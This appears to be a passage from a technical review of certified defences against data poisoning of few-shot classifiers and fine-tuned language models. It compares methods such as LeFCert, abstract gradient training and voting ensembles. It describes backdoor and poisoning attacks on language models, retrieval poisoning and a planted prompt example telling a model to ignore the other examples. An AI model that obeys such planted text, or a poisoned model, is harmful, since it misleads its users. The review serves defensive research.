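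The first sum in the score is also a total rather than an average. With the default $K'$, the sum has one distance when K is odd and two when K is even. So the same $\lambda$ gives the class names twice as much relative weight in a 5-shot task as in a 10-shot one.

### Certified accuracy on images and graphs

The main tests used 5-way 10-shot tasks with a total budget and the default $K' = 4$. For images, Lai and colleagues drew ten tasks from each dataset and classified one test input per class, giving 50 predictions per dataset. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean support sets (T = 0) and the percentage certified accuracy at T = 3. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the 50 predictions using Wilson's method.

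| Method | CIFAR-FS, T = 0 | CIFAR-FS, T = 3 | tieredImageNet, T = 0 | tieredImageNet, T = 3 | Birds, T = 0 | Birds, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80 | 48 (35–61) | 82 | 56 (42–69) | 86 | 46 (33–60) |
| DPA | 88 | 60 (46–72) | 88 | 66 (52–78) | 94 | 66 (52–78) |
| FCert | 88 | 72 (58–83) | 92 | 70 (56–81) | 96 | 66 (52–78) |
| LeFCert | 98 | 96 (87–99) | 98 | 92 (81–97) | 96 | 84 (71–92) |

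LeFCert had the highest certified accuracy at T = 3 on all three datasets. Its interval lies above FCert's on CIFAR-FS, only just above it on tieredImageNet, and overlaps it on the bird photographs. An overlap doesn't show that the methods are equally good. If both methods classified the same 50 inputs, counting the inputs on which they disagreed would be a more sensitive test. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the intervals show, because they treat all 50 predictions as independent, even though the five predictions in each task share a support set.

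At T = 1, the lead over FCert was 14 points on CIFAR-FS, 8 on tieredImageNet and 6 on the bird dataset. At T = 5, all four methods scored zero. The cap on cosine distance bounds the scores for up to five altered samples in a class of ten, one more than $K'$, but those bounds were too wide to certify any of these predictions.

The graph tests used Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of research papers linked by citations. The task is to identify a paper's subject. The encoder was GraphCLIP, which places a paper and its citation neighbourhood in the same space as text, much as CLIP does for images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

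| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nearest neighbours | 74 | 58 | 37 | 20 | 9 |
| Cora | DPA | 75 | 57 | 41 | 26 | 9 |
| Cora | FCert | 71 | 65 | 50 | 31 | 18 |
| Cora | LeFCert | 79 | 69 | 63 | 45 | 27 |
| CiteSeer | Nearest neighbours | 59 | 49 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| CiteSeer | DPA | 65 | 52 | 35 | 16 | 2 |
| CiteSeer | FCert | 53 | 47 | 34 | 19 | 6 |
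| CiteSeer | LeFCert | 65 | 62 | 57 | 49 | 25 |

Lai and colleagues describe the CiteSeer result at T = 3 as a 157% improvement over FCert. Certified accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, which is a large gain in absolute terms too. The graph results must use a different number of test inputs from 50, because 50 predictions can't produce a figure such as 79%.

FCert was less accurate than DPA on clean support sets, by 4 points on Cora and 12 on CiteSeer. Trimming seems to reduce accuracy more when the encoder separates the classes poorly, because the discarded distances then contain information needed for classification.

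In the graph certificates, "altering a support sample" must also be read narrowly, as altering one input to the encoder. The input for each paper includes papers up to three citations away, so an attacker who edits one paper in the underlying collection might change the feature vectors of several support samples, or of the test input itself. The certificate covers T altered inputs, but editing T papers may alter more than T.

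### A classifier that uses only the class names

Setting $\lambda = 0$ turns LeFCert into FCert, so comparing the two shows how much the class names add to the pictures. Lai and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply without the names. They did not report results with the names alone.

That second classifier assigns the test input to the class with the smallest $s_c$, a method called zero-shot classification. The bird club could build it by typing in the names of its five species, without collecting any photographs. The classifier's certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every poisoning size, provided the attacker can't change the names or the encoder. Lai and colleagues describe this method in their background section and call its performance "limited", but they don't include it in their results tables.

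As a close comparison, Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, tested a large version of CLIP with class names only, support images only, and both. On 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, names alone gave 98.5% accuracy, averaged over 10,000 tasks. Averaging the five support images in each class gave 96.5%, and combining names and images gave no more than names alone. For graphs, *GraphCLIP* (2024) reports the encoder's accuracy with names only. The table sets these figures beside LeFCert's certified accuracy, in per cent.

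| Dataset | Names only, any T | LeFCert, T = 0 | LeFCert, T = 1 | LeFCert, T = 3 | LeFCert, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 98.5 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| Birds | 92.0 | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |
| Cora | 67.3 | 79 | 69 | 45 | 0 |
| CiteSeer | 63.1 | 65 | 62 | 49 | 0 |

On all four datasets, names-only accuracy is higher than LeFCert's certified accuracy from T = 3 onwards, and it doesn't change even if the attacker replaces the whole support set. With clean support sets, LeFCert is more accurate on three of the datasets, so unaltered support samples do seem to help.

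The comparison isn't exact. The names-only tests on birds (up to 30 classes), Cora (seven) and CiteSeer (six) had more classes than LeFCert's 5-way tasks, which should put names-only at a disadvantage. The graph figures come from randomly chosen papers rather than equal numbers from each class, and Lai and colleagues describe a graph encoder with narrower layers than the one used for the *GraphCLIP* figures.

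The version of CLIP matters too. Lai and colleagues don't state theirs, but FCert's 88% on clean CIFAR-FS support sets suggests a weaker encoder than the one Ferragu and colleagues used. A smaller version picks the right name out of all 100 in CIFAR-100 for 65.1% of images, according to *Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems* (2023). Choosing among five names is much easier. If an average of two of the 99 wrong names score above the right one, the error rate with four randomly chosen wrong names is at most 4 × 2/99, or about 8%. A small CLIP might therefore fall below LeFCert's 96% at T = 3, but it would still be far above LeFCert at T = 5.

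Class names work less well when there are many similar classes. *A streamlined Approach to Multimodal Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning for Fine-Grained Datasets* (2024) reports 44.4% accuracy for CLIP with names alone on a dataset of 200 bird species. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025), average accuracy across several datasets was 62.3% with names alone, and the best few-shot method raised it to 79.1% with eight support samples per class. With one sample per class, the worst method averaged 58.3%, which is lower than with names alone.

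Some class names give the encoder almost no information. Ferragu and colleagues found that names alone gave 23% accuracy on photographs of fungi labelled with scientific names, compared with 59% for support images. On handwritten characters with names such as "Tagalog character 1", the figures were 6% and 69%. Such tasks most need a certified few-shot classifier, and LeFCert's heavy weight on the names could well do harm there. Lai and colleagues report that results are not sensitive to $\lambda$, so they used one value for all their image datasets. But CLIP matches the names in those datasets to images fairly well, and for graphs they set $\lambda$ to 0.7.

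A small change would keep more of the protection that names offer. LeFCert lets the attacker reach the text term through $w_c$, which is why its certificate disappears once half of a class is altered, however clearly the names favour one answer. Suppose instead that the text term had a fixed weight, and that the first term were an average. The average of cosine distances always lies between 0 and 2, so no poisoned support set could change a prediction $\hat{y}$ for which

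$$\lambda\,(s_c - s_{\hat{y}}) > 2 \quad \text{for every rival class } c.$$

With $\lambda = 25$, a prediction would get an unlimited certificate only if the test input were closer to its own class name than to any other by more than 0.08. The difference in the worked example is 0.07, so that prediction would just miss.

### Attackers who can change each picture only slightly

The certificates so far hold even if the attacker replaces a picture entirely. LeFCert-L covers only attacks that alter at most T samples and keep each altered picture within an l2 distance $r$ of its original. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the picture.

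The difficulty is that a tiny change to a picture can move an ordinary encoder's feature vector a long way. LeFCert-L therefore uses a smoothed encoder, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, encodes each copy, and averages the feature vectors. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and every feature vector has length 1, the smoothed encoder $g_s$ satisfies

$$\|g_s(x) - g_s(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

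*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proves this result by bounding how fast the average changes as the picture moves in a direction $v$ of length 1. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, the rate of change is the average of $g(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon\cdot v)/\sigma^2$. Since $g$ always has length 1, the rate can't exceed the average of $|\varepsilon\cdot v|/\sigma^2$. Here $\varepsilon\cdot v$ is a single Gaussian number whose average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $L$. The bound therefore doesn't get worse as pictures get larger.

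Pautov and colleagues used the bound against evasion. If a test image's smoothed vector is a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary between two classes, no change to the image smaller than $\gamma/L$ can move the vector across that boundary. Their printed formula for $\gamma$ divides by the square of the distance between the two class averages, but it should divide by the distance itself. This would overstate the certificate when the averages are less than 1 apart, though LeFCert-L doesn't use that formula.

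Lai and colleagues apply the bound to support images. They set $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, so $L$ is about 0.8 and an altered image's smoothed vector can move by at most 0.08. Its distances to the test input and to the class name can therefore each change by at most the same amount. LeFCert-L tries every possible set of altered images within a class, shifts their distances by the full 0.08, and records the worst score. With ten images per class, there are at most 252 sets of any given size.

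Heavy noise makes images hard to recognise. LeFCert-LD therefore uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before encoding it. The bound still holds because it requires only that the final feature vectors have length 1. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, again from 50 predictions per row.

| Dataset | Variant | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
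|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 76 | 70 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 68 | 52 | 38 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-L | 84 | 66 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 96 | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 | 28 |
| Birds | LeFCert-L | 80 | 70 | 48 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| Birds | LeFCert-LD | 90 | 80 | 70 | 54 | 28 | 22 |

Lai and colleagues emphasise the 48% at T = 7 on tieredImageNet, where every rival method scores zero. But the 48% is for an attacker who can change seven pictures only slightly, while the rival methods' zeros are for one who can replace them with anything. The 95% interval for the 48% figure runs from 35% to 61%.

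At T = 3, plain LeFCert has much higher certified accuracy than either variant on all three datasets, and its certificate covers small changes as well as large ones. The variants are useful only when the attacker may alter more samples than plain LeFCert can certify against.

Denoising raised clean accuracy on tieredImageNet and the bird images but lowered it on CIFAR-FS from 76% to 68%, a difference of four predictions. For tieredImageNet, Lai and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the source of tieredImageNet. The training data may have included the test pictures, which would make the model unusually good at restoring them.

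### How small is a radius of 0.1?

Lai and colleagues don't state the scale on which they measure colour values. Of the usual choices, a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change a picture the most. On that scale, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one brightness level out of 255. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly across all the values, each can change by about 0.07 of a level, or just under half a level in the smaller CIFAR-FS pictures.

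Published attacks change pictures by far more than the certified radius. Xu, Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels per pixel in their attacks on photographs, as Liu and colleagues did for their backdoor, and Oldewage and colleagues allowed up to about 13 in their main tests. A change of 8 levels throughout a 224 by 224 picture has an l2 size of about 12, which is 120 times the certified radius. On a CIFAR-FS picture, the same change would be about 17 times the radius. LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD therefore give no guarantee against these attacks, even though many of the altered pictures would be hard for people to tell from the originals.

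Choosing a larger radius wouldn't solve this. Two smoothed feature vectors are at most 2 apart, so with $\sigma = 1$ the bound is uninformative once $r$ reaches 2.5. More noise would make the bound useful at larger radii, but $\sigma = 1$ already equals the full range of pixel brightness, from 0 to 1.

### Does the smoothed certificate allow for sampling error?

Nobody can compute the smoothed encoder exactly, because it averages over infinitely many noisy copies. Lai and colleagues use 1,000 copies and add a margin for the error, which they derive from Hoeffding's inequality. This limits how far an average of $n$ independent numbers is likely to be from its true value. For numbers within a range of width 2, the margin is

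$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of error that the user accepts. They don't say what $\alpha$ they used. With 1,000 copies, the margin is 0.09 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.12 for $\alpha = 0.001$. Both are larger than the 0.08 that the attacker can add to a distance, so a user who wanted stronger certificates might gain more from extra copies than from a better bound on the attack.

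The argument also has a gap, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of distances, whereas LeFCert-L needs the distance between two averages. Pautov and colleagues had already pointed out this problem, and they avoid it by splitting the noisy copies into two independent halves and multiplying the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance.

A wider margin would close the gap. McDiarmid's inequality shows that an average of 1,000 vectors of length 1 is within 0.15 of its true value with 99.9% probability. The distance between two such averages therefore needs a margin of 0.30, and covering every support sample at once would need slightly more. The typical error is much smaller, at most about 0.03 for each average, so the margin Lai and colleagues use is probably large enough in practice, although their proof doesn't establish this. Using 100,000 copies would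 shrink the proven margin by a factor of ten, but the calculation would take 100 times as long.

LeFCert-LD is already slow. Lai and colleagues report that ten tieredImageNet tasks took 51 seconds with LeFCert-L and 3,678 seconds, about an hour, with LeFCert-LD. However, their text gives the same figures for a single task. If each task needs 1,000 noisy copies of each of 50 support samples and five test inputs, ten tasks need 550,000 images. An hour seems short for denoising that many on one graphics card, so the reported time may leave out part of the work. Plain LeFCert took 2 to 9 seconds for ten tasks, about the same as FCert.

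### One poisoned set for many test inputs

LeFCert-C calculates a joint certificate for many test inputs. Jia et al. and Chen et al. developed this kind of certificate for larger training sets.

Suppose the bird club has two test photographs, a finch and a robin, and the attacker may alter two samples. The attacker can change the finch prediction only by altering two finch samples, and the robin prediction only by altering two robin samples. Neither prediction is certified at T = 2 by itself, but no single attack can change both.

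LeFCert-C lists every way of dividing the T alterations among the classes, counts the predictions whose score limits no longer guarantee the answer under each division, and takes the highest count as the worst case. With five classes and four alterations, there are only 126 divisions, including those that leave some of the budget unspent. The result is still conservative because the calculation fixes only the number of altered samples in each class. It allows different samples within a class to be altered for different test inputs, whereas a real attack uses the same poisoned set for all of them.

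The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at T = 4, again for 5-way 10-shot tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 37 | 49 | 17 | 7 |
| LeFCert | 90 | 71 | 24 | 15 |
| LeFCert-C | 94 | 85 | 41 | 31 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison, because they use the same classifier and differ only in whether predictions are certified separately or jointly. Joint certification raised certified accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-FS and by 14 to 17 points on the other three datasets. A joint certificate always certifies at least as many of the same predictions as separate certificates do, so the improvement isn't an accident of sampling. Lai and colleagues also report a 154% improvement of LeFCert-C over FCert on CIFAR-FS, but most of that comes from the class names, and FCert could use the same joint calculation.

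Each column comes from a single task, with one choice of five classes and one support set. The protocol specifies 100 test inputs per class, though the table of running times lists 100 in total. Either way, testing more inputs from the same task doesn't measure how much the results vary between tasks, and that variation may be large. On Cora, LeFCert was 8 points more accurate than FCert on clean support sets in the main tests but only 1 point more accurate in this task.

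The joint calculation took between 5 and 7 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for separate certificates.

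## Can fine-tuned and prompted models be certified as well?

Researchers have certified fine-tuned models, including language models with up to four billion parameters, but the methods that work at this scale need hundreds or thousands of training examples. With a few dozen examples, their guarantees are usually too weak to be useful. A linear layer on a frozen encoder is easier to certify if the attacker can change only labels, because the user can retrain the layer for every possible attack. A brief search found no certificate for labelled examples in a language model's prompt, although voting would provide a simple one.

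### Why training makes the proof harder

FCert's proof works because each support sample contributes only its distance to the test input, and that distance doesn't depend on the other samples.

In linear probing, the optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps, and each step depends on how badly the current weights fit every sample. An altered sample changes the first step, which changes how strongly the clean samples affect the second, and so on. A proof has to account for these effects over the whole training run.

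Fine-tuning the encoder adds another difficulty, because the altered samples also change the feature vector of the test input. Prompt tuning trains only a few extra input vectors and leaves the rest of the model frozen, but the effect of those vectors passes through every layer of the network. Placing the examples in a language model's prompt involves no training, but the model processes the examples and the question as one text, so any example can change the effect of the others.

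### Bounding every weight

One approach is to calculate a range for each weight that contains every value poisoned training could produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, do this alongside ordinary training. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Use the current ranges of the weights to calculate a range for the network's output on each training sample.
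2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for each sample's gradient, which determines how that sample would change the weights.
3. Widen the range of the average gradient to allow for T altered samples.
4. Use the result to update the range of every weight.

Suppose the attacker can replace T samples with anything, and a training step uses a batch of $b$ samples. For each weight, the upper limit on the average gradient is

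$$\overline{\Delta} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b-T} u_i + T\kappa\right),$$

where $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots$ are the upper limits for the clean samples in order, and $\kappa$ is the largest gradient that the user allows. The lower limit works the same way in reverse.

If the attacker can replace samples arbitrarily, the user has to train with gradients capped at $\kappa$, because without the cap one replaced sample could have an unlimited effect. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier version of this work, presents the method as suitable for unmodified training algorithms, but that is true only when the attacker can make limited changes.

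After training, the user certifies a prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The guarantee assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings are the same with and without the attack. The calculation usually adds less than twice the normal training time.

In the experiment closest to linear probing, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small image network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. They had pre-trained the network without one rare kind of abnormality, which appeared in half of each 6,000-scan batch used for fine-tuning. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of those with the rare abnormality. Beyond that point, the user would have a better guarantee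 without fine-tuning. When the attacker could instead change pixel values by slightly more than 0.02, that point came at about 500 scans.

The largest network they certified predicts steering angles from road images. They fine-tuned only its last few layers, on a video with difficult lighting, and certified an upper limit on its average error if some of the recorded angles were wrong. This limit rose quickly as they allowed larger errors in those angles.

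On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's 3,000 voting classifiers had higher certified accuracy against changed labels than Abstract Gradient Training in every comparison. The classifiers took about 20 hours to train, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

The ranges are loose for two reasons. Each weight's range assumes the worst attack on that weight, although no single attack could be the worst for all of them. The ranges also never narrow, because each step adds the gradient's uncertainty to the weight's existing uncertainty. Real training often pulls the weights back towards a similar solution after a disturbance, but this calculation can't account for that.

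Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a toy task with 128 training samples and a classifier with ten weights, where the attacker could change one label. The table gives the combined width of the ten ranges for the quick method above and for three slower methods that solve an optimisation problem over the whole training run.

| Method | Combined width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ranges | 339.7 | 2.2 |
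| Linear programming | 207.7 | 157 |
| Mixed-integer linear programming | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Mixed-integer quadratic programming | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The ranges in the last row are as narrow as possible, because each weight reaches each of its limits under some label change. The quick ranges are about 22 times as wide. They work better with large batches, short training runs and two-class tasks, but a few-shot task has little data and often more than two classes.

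### Encoding the whole training run

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, go further and calculate the worst attack itself. They describe the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. In outline, a solver has to find

$$\max J(\theta^{(N)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i} \delta_i^{(t)}, \quad \sum_i s_i \le T.$$

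Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes the weights after step $t$ of $N$, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient from sample $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker alters that sample and 0 otherwise. The objective $J$ can be the number of mistakes on a set of test inputs. Further constraints describe how the gradients depend on the weights and the altered data.

The solver repeatedly divides the possible attacks into smaller groups and discards any group that can't contain a better attack than the best found so far. Every solution it finds is an attack that would work. It also keeps an upper limit on the damage from any attack, and this limit is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time. If the best attack found reaches the limit, the certificate is exact. As with Abstract Gradient Training, the result applies only to one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

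But the problems have to be very small. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer, on 80 to 320 training samples with four to ten features each. They gave the solver an hour and eight processor threads. On a two-class task with 100 samples and nine features, it could prove the worst case for up to five changed labels. With six or more, it produced a valid limit but could not prove that any attack reached it.

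The earlier, looser methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting tested. That is a bad sign for using the quick method on a support set, which is usually even smaller.

### A linear probe on 25 photographs

Suppose the bird club trains a linear probe on its 25 photographs, using an encoder that returns 512 numbers per picture. The probe has 2,565 weights and offsets. In one test, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues used a model with five and trained it for 16 steps, so the solver had to track 80 values. For the same number of steps, the probe would need about 41,000, not counting the gradients. Exact certification against replaced photographs is therefore a much larger problem than any they solved.

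*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* avoids the training run by proving a result about all linear classifiers at once, for two-class tasks. The aim is to find the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier would fit all the labels and also give the attacker's answer on the test input. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

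With a few-shot probe, though, the answer is usually zero. With 512 features and only 26 pictures, including the test input, there is nearly always a linear classifier that fits every original label and gives the test input whatever label the attacker wants. A useful certificate has to account for which classifier training would produce.

If the attacker can change only labels, the club can try every attack. In a 5-way task, there are 100 ways to change one of the 25 labels and 4,800 ways to change two. Wang and colleagues needed about a tenth of a second to fit a linear probe, so fitting a probe for all 4,900 attacks would take about eight minutes. This would give an exact certificate for any number of test photographs, provided that training is repeatable. Allowing three changed labels would take just over four hours.

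Some probes don't even need this search. Ridge regression fits a linear layer by penalising squared errors and large weights, and it scores class $c$ as

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i^c,$$

where $y_i^c$ is 1 if sample $i$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The number $a_i$ depends on the pictures but not on the labels, so changing one label leaves the influence of every other sample unchanged. The user can therefore rank the label changes by how much they help the attacker.

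*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to compute exact certificates quickly. The paper applies the method to very wide neural networks trained on features from a frozen encoder, but the same calculation works for a linear layer. With a support vector machine, a related classifier, it certifies some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels out of 50,000.

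Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that voting may need far fewer groups than Levine and Feizi used. The usual proof assumes that one changed label can always change a classifier's vote, but they instead calculated how many changes each classifier could withstand. On CIFAR-10, half of the correct predictions could then survive 219 changed labels with ten groups, and 173 with 1,000 groups. Their calculation wouldn't help much if each group had one photograph per species, since changing one label could easily change that group's vote.

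Replaced photographs are harder to certify against, because each $a_i$ then depends on the photographs the attacker has inserted. Support vector machines are an exception. They give each sample a weight between 0 and a cap that the user chooses, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if the cap is low enough, every weight equals the cap whatever the labels are. If all feature vectors have length 1, a cap of $1/n$ is always low enough, so the proof also covers replaced photographs.

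For a two-species task, the classifier then adds up the similarities between the test photograph and the finches, subtracts those for the robins, and predicts "finch" if the result is positive. Each similarity is between −1 and 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for each of five finches and −0.2 for each of five robins, so the total is 4. Replacing a finch can lower the total by at most 1.6, and replacing a robin by at most 1.2. Any two replacements can therefore lower it by at most 3.2, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

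These invented similarities are favourable, because encoders such as CLIP often give even unrelated pictures positive similarities. If the values were 0.8 for the finches and 0.6 for the robins, the total would be 1 and a single replacement could change the prediction. The user could spread the similarities out by subtracting an average feature vector from that of every picture, but would have to calculate the average from trusted pictures.

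A probe with such a low cap has barely been trained to correct its errors. The proof is easy because the probe just compares sums of similarities, much as ProtoNet compares distances to averages. A user willing to give up that much training might as well use FCert, which also limits the effect of extreme samples. For an ordinary linear probe and an attacker who can replace images, voting still gives the most practical certificate.

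### Certifying generated text

Voting treats each model as a black box, so it works however the user trains the models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to language models. They divide the fine-tuning data into separate shards, fine-tune one copy of the model on each, and let the copies vote on every token (a word or part of a word).

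The ordinary voting certificate guarantees that a token won't change. This is often stricter than necessary, since a good answer might begin with either "You should" or "Please". Targeted Partition Aggregation instead calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to alter to produce a particular harmful token.

For example, suppose ten models cast five votes for "water", four for "soap" and one for "bleach". Changing a single vote could make "soap" win, so the usual certificate guarantees nothing. But an attacker would have to change three votes to make "bleach" win. Moving two votes from "water" and one from "soap" would give "bleach" four votes and leave the others with three each. With only two changes, "bleach" would have at most three votes and one of the others would have at least four, so the user can rule out "bleach" for up to two changed votes.

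Longer answers are harder to certify, because changing one token can affect every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on each token before generating the next, and the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but small differences in wording split the vote.

Their largest experiment by number of models used 50,000 examples of an AI assistant choosing between software tools. They divided the examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the examples, equivalent to 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant produce a different valid tool call. Each insertion or deletion counts as one change, so replacing an example may count as two. With 500 models voting,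 the limit is about 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous.

The fine-tuned assistant chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Poisoned fine-tuning data can't affect the original model, so the user accepts some risk in return for an improvement of 27 percentage points. The certificate also covers wrong choices, which made up a third of the total.

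Running all 500 models on one graphics card took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the models in parallel on enough cards would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate from 249 to 163.

The largest model was Qwen1.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of it on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless answers. The table shows its certified results. The first two rows give results for a version of voting with a run-off, and the last two concern one particular harmful answer to each prompt.

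| Measure | 1 altered example | 5 altered examples | 9 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Average number of tokens before the harmful answer becomes possible | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| The same, certifying many prompts jointly | 26.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |

The guarantees against harmful answers hold against much more poisoning, but they cover only the exact wording tested. An attacker might still succeed by getting the model to express the same harmful idea in other words. The joint figures are higher because the attacker has to spread the altered examples across many prompts.

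Voting also helped against a real backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the 20 models voting together.

None of this transfers easily to a small support set. Each of the 500 shards contained four times as many examples as the bird club has. A vote among five fine-tuned encoders could withstand at most two changed votes.

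### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also act as a few-shot classifier if the user puts labelled examples in its prompt, followed by the text to classify. An attacker who controls one example can then change its text or label. The 2023 paper *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* studies this kind of attack and notes that the choice, order and labels of the examples can all strongly affect the results even without an attacker.

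*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompts as a possible defence instead. Adding clean examples to the prompt improved the performance of models whose fine-tuning data had been poisoned, though only against some attacks. This defence requires examples the user can trust, which a user with a poisoned support set lacks.

The closest certificate covers documents rather than labelled examples. Many systems search a collection for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, so an attacker may be able to plant a false passage in the collection. As Ghitu and Wicker explain, Xiang and colleagues (2024) give the model each passage separately and then combine the answers. One false passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

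The same idea should work for labelled examples. A user with five examples of each of five topics could write five prompts, each with one example per topic, and take a majority vote. If all five answers agree, replacing any two examples can't change the result, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This takes five runs of the model and no training. However, as with other voting methods, altering one example of every topic could affect all five prompts.

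If the attacker can change only labels, the user could keep all 25 examples together and run the model on each of the 4,900 possible prompts with one or two changed labels. This would give an exact certificate but require considerable computation for each text. If the attacker can rewrite the examples, the user can't check every possible prompt, because a replacement could contain anything, including an instruction to ignore the other examples. A user who only wants to sort texts into classes can avoid this problem by using a text encoder with FCert.

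## What can still go wrong when the certificate is valid?

A valid certificate proves that altering up to T support samples can't change a prediction. The prediction can still be wrong if the attacker altered more than T samples or tampered with the encoder or the test input. In the last two cases, the proof is still correct, and the user may see a wrong answer with the largest possible certificate.

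The assumption about T is the hardest to justify, because no calculation on the support set can supply the number.

### When half of a class may be altered

The earlier example of swapped cats and dogs showed that a classifier that knows the classes only from five support samples each cannot guarantee correct answers when more than two samples per class are altered. A similar limit applies to any number of samples per class if the classifier treats the classes alike, meaning that swapping the labels of two classes also swaps its answers.

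Suppose the clean set $D$ contains K finches and K robins, and the classifier predicts "finch" for a test photograph. Let $D'$ be the same set with the two labels swapped, so that the classifier predicts "robin". Now exchange only half of the finches with half of the robins and call the result $D_m$. If K is even, this set lies halfway between the other two:

$$D_m \in \mathcal{B}(D, K/2) \quad \text{and} \quad D_m \in \mathcal{B}(D', K/2),$$

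counting alterations per class. If "finch" had a certificate of K/2 on $D$, the classifier would have to predict "finch" on $D_m$. Because it treats the classes alike, "robin" would have the same certificate on $D'$, and the classifier would also have to predict "robin" on $D_m$. It can't do both, so no such certificate exists. If K is odd, the same contradiction appears at (K+1)/2.

The per-class certificate can therefore be at most (K−1)/2 rounded down, which is also the most that FCert can trim. Under a total budget, the same argument gives a limit of K−1.

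With one or two samples per class, the per-class limit is zero, so neither trimming nor any other rule of this kind can certify anything under a per-class budget. Under a total budget with K = 2, the fixed-distance vote described earlier could withstand any single alteration if the encoder separated the classes perfectly. FCert can't certify against even one alteration in that case, because it has too few distances to trim any.

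The argument works only if the classes are interchangeable and the attacker can reach the halfway set. Classes with names aren't interchangeable, because an attacker who swaps the photographs doesn't change the names.

If an attacker can change each picture only slightly, they can't produce the halfway set, because a few faint changes don't turn a picture of a finch into a picture of a robin. This is why the smoothed variants by Lai and colleagues can certify some predictions even when seven of ten samples are altered.

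Trusted samples help in a similar way. If club members took three of the five finch photographs themselves, an attacker can alter at most two, so a certificate of 2 covers every possible attack on that class. Even one trusted photograph per species is enough for a 1-shot classifier that nobody can poison, though a 1-shot classifier is less accurate.

### A detector for attacks that trimming can't cover

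When an attacker replaces all five samples of a class, trimming discards four of the altered distances and keeps the fifth. Tan and colleagues built their detector for this attack. It checks for changes to the images that smoothing or redrawing them would destroy.

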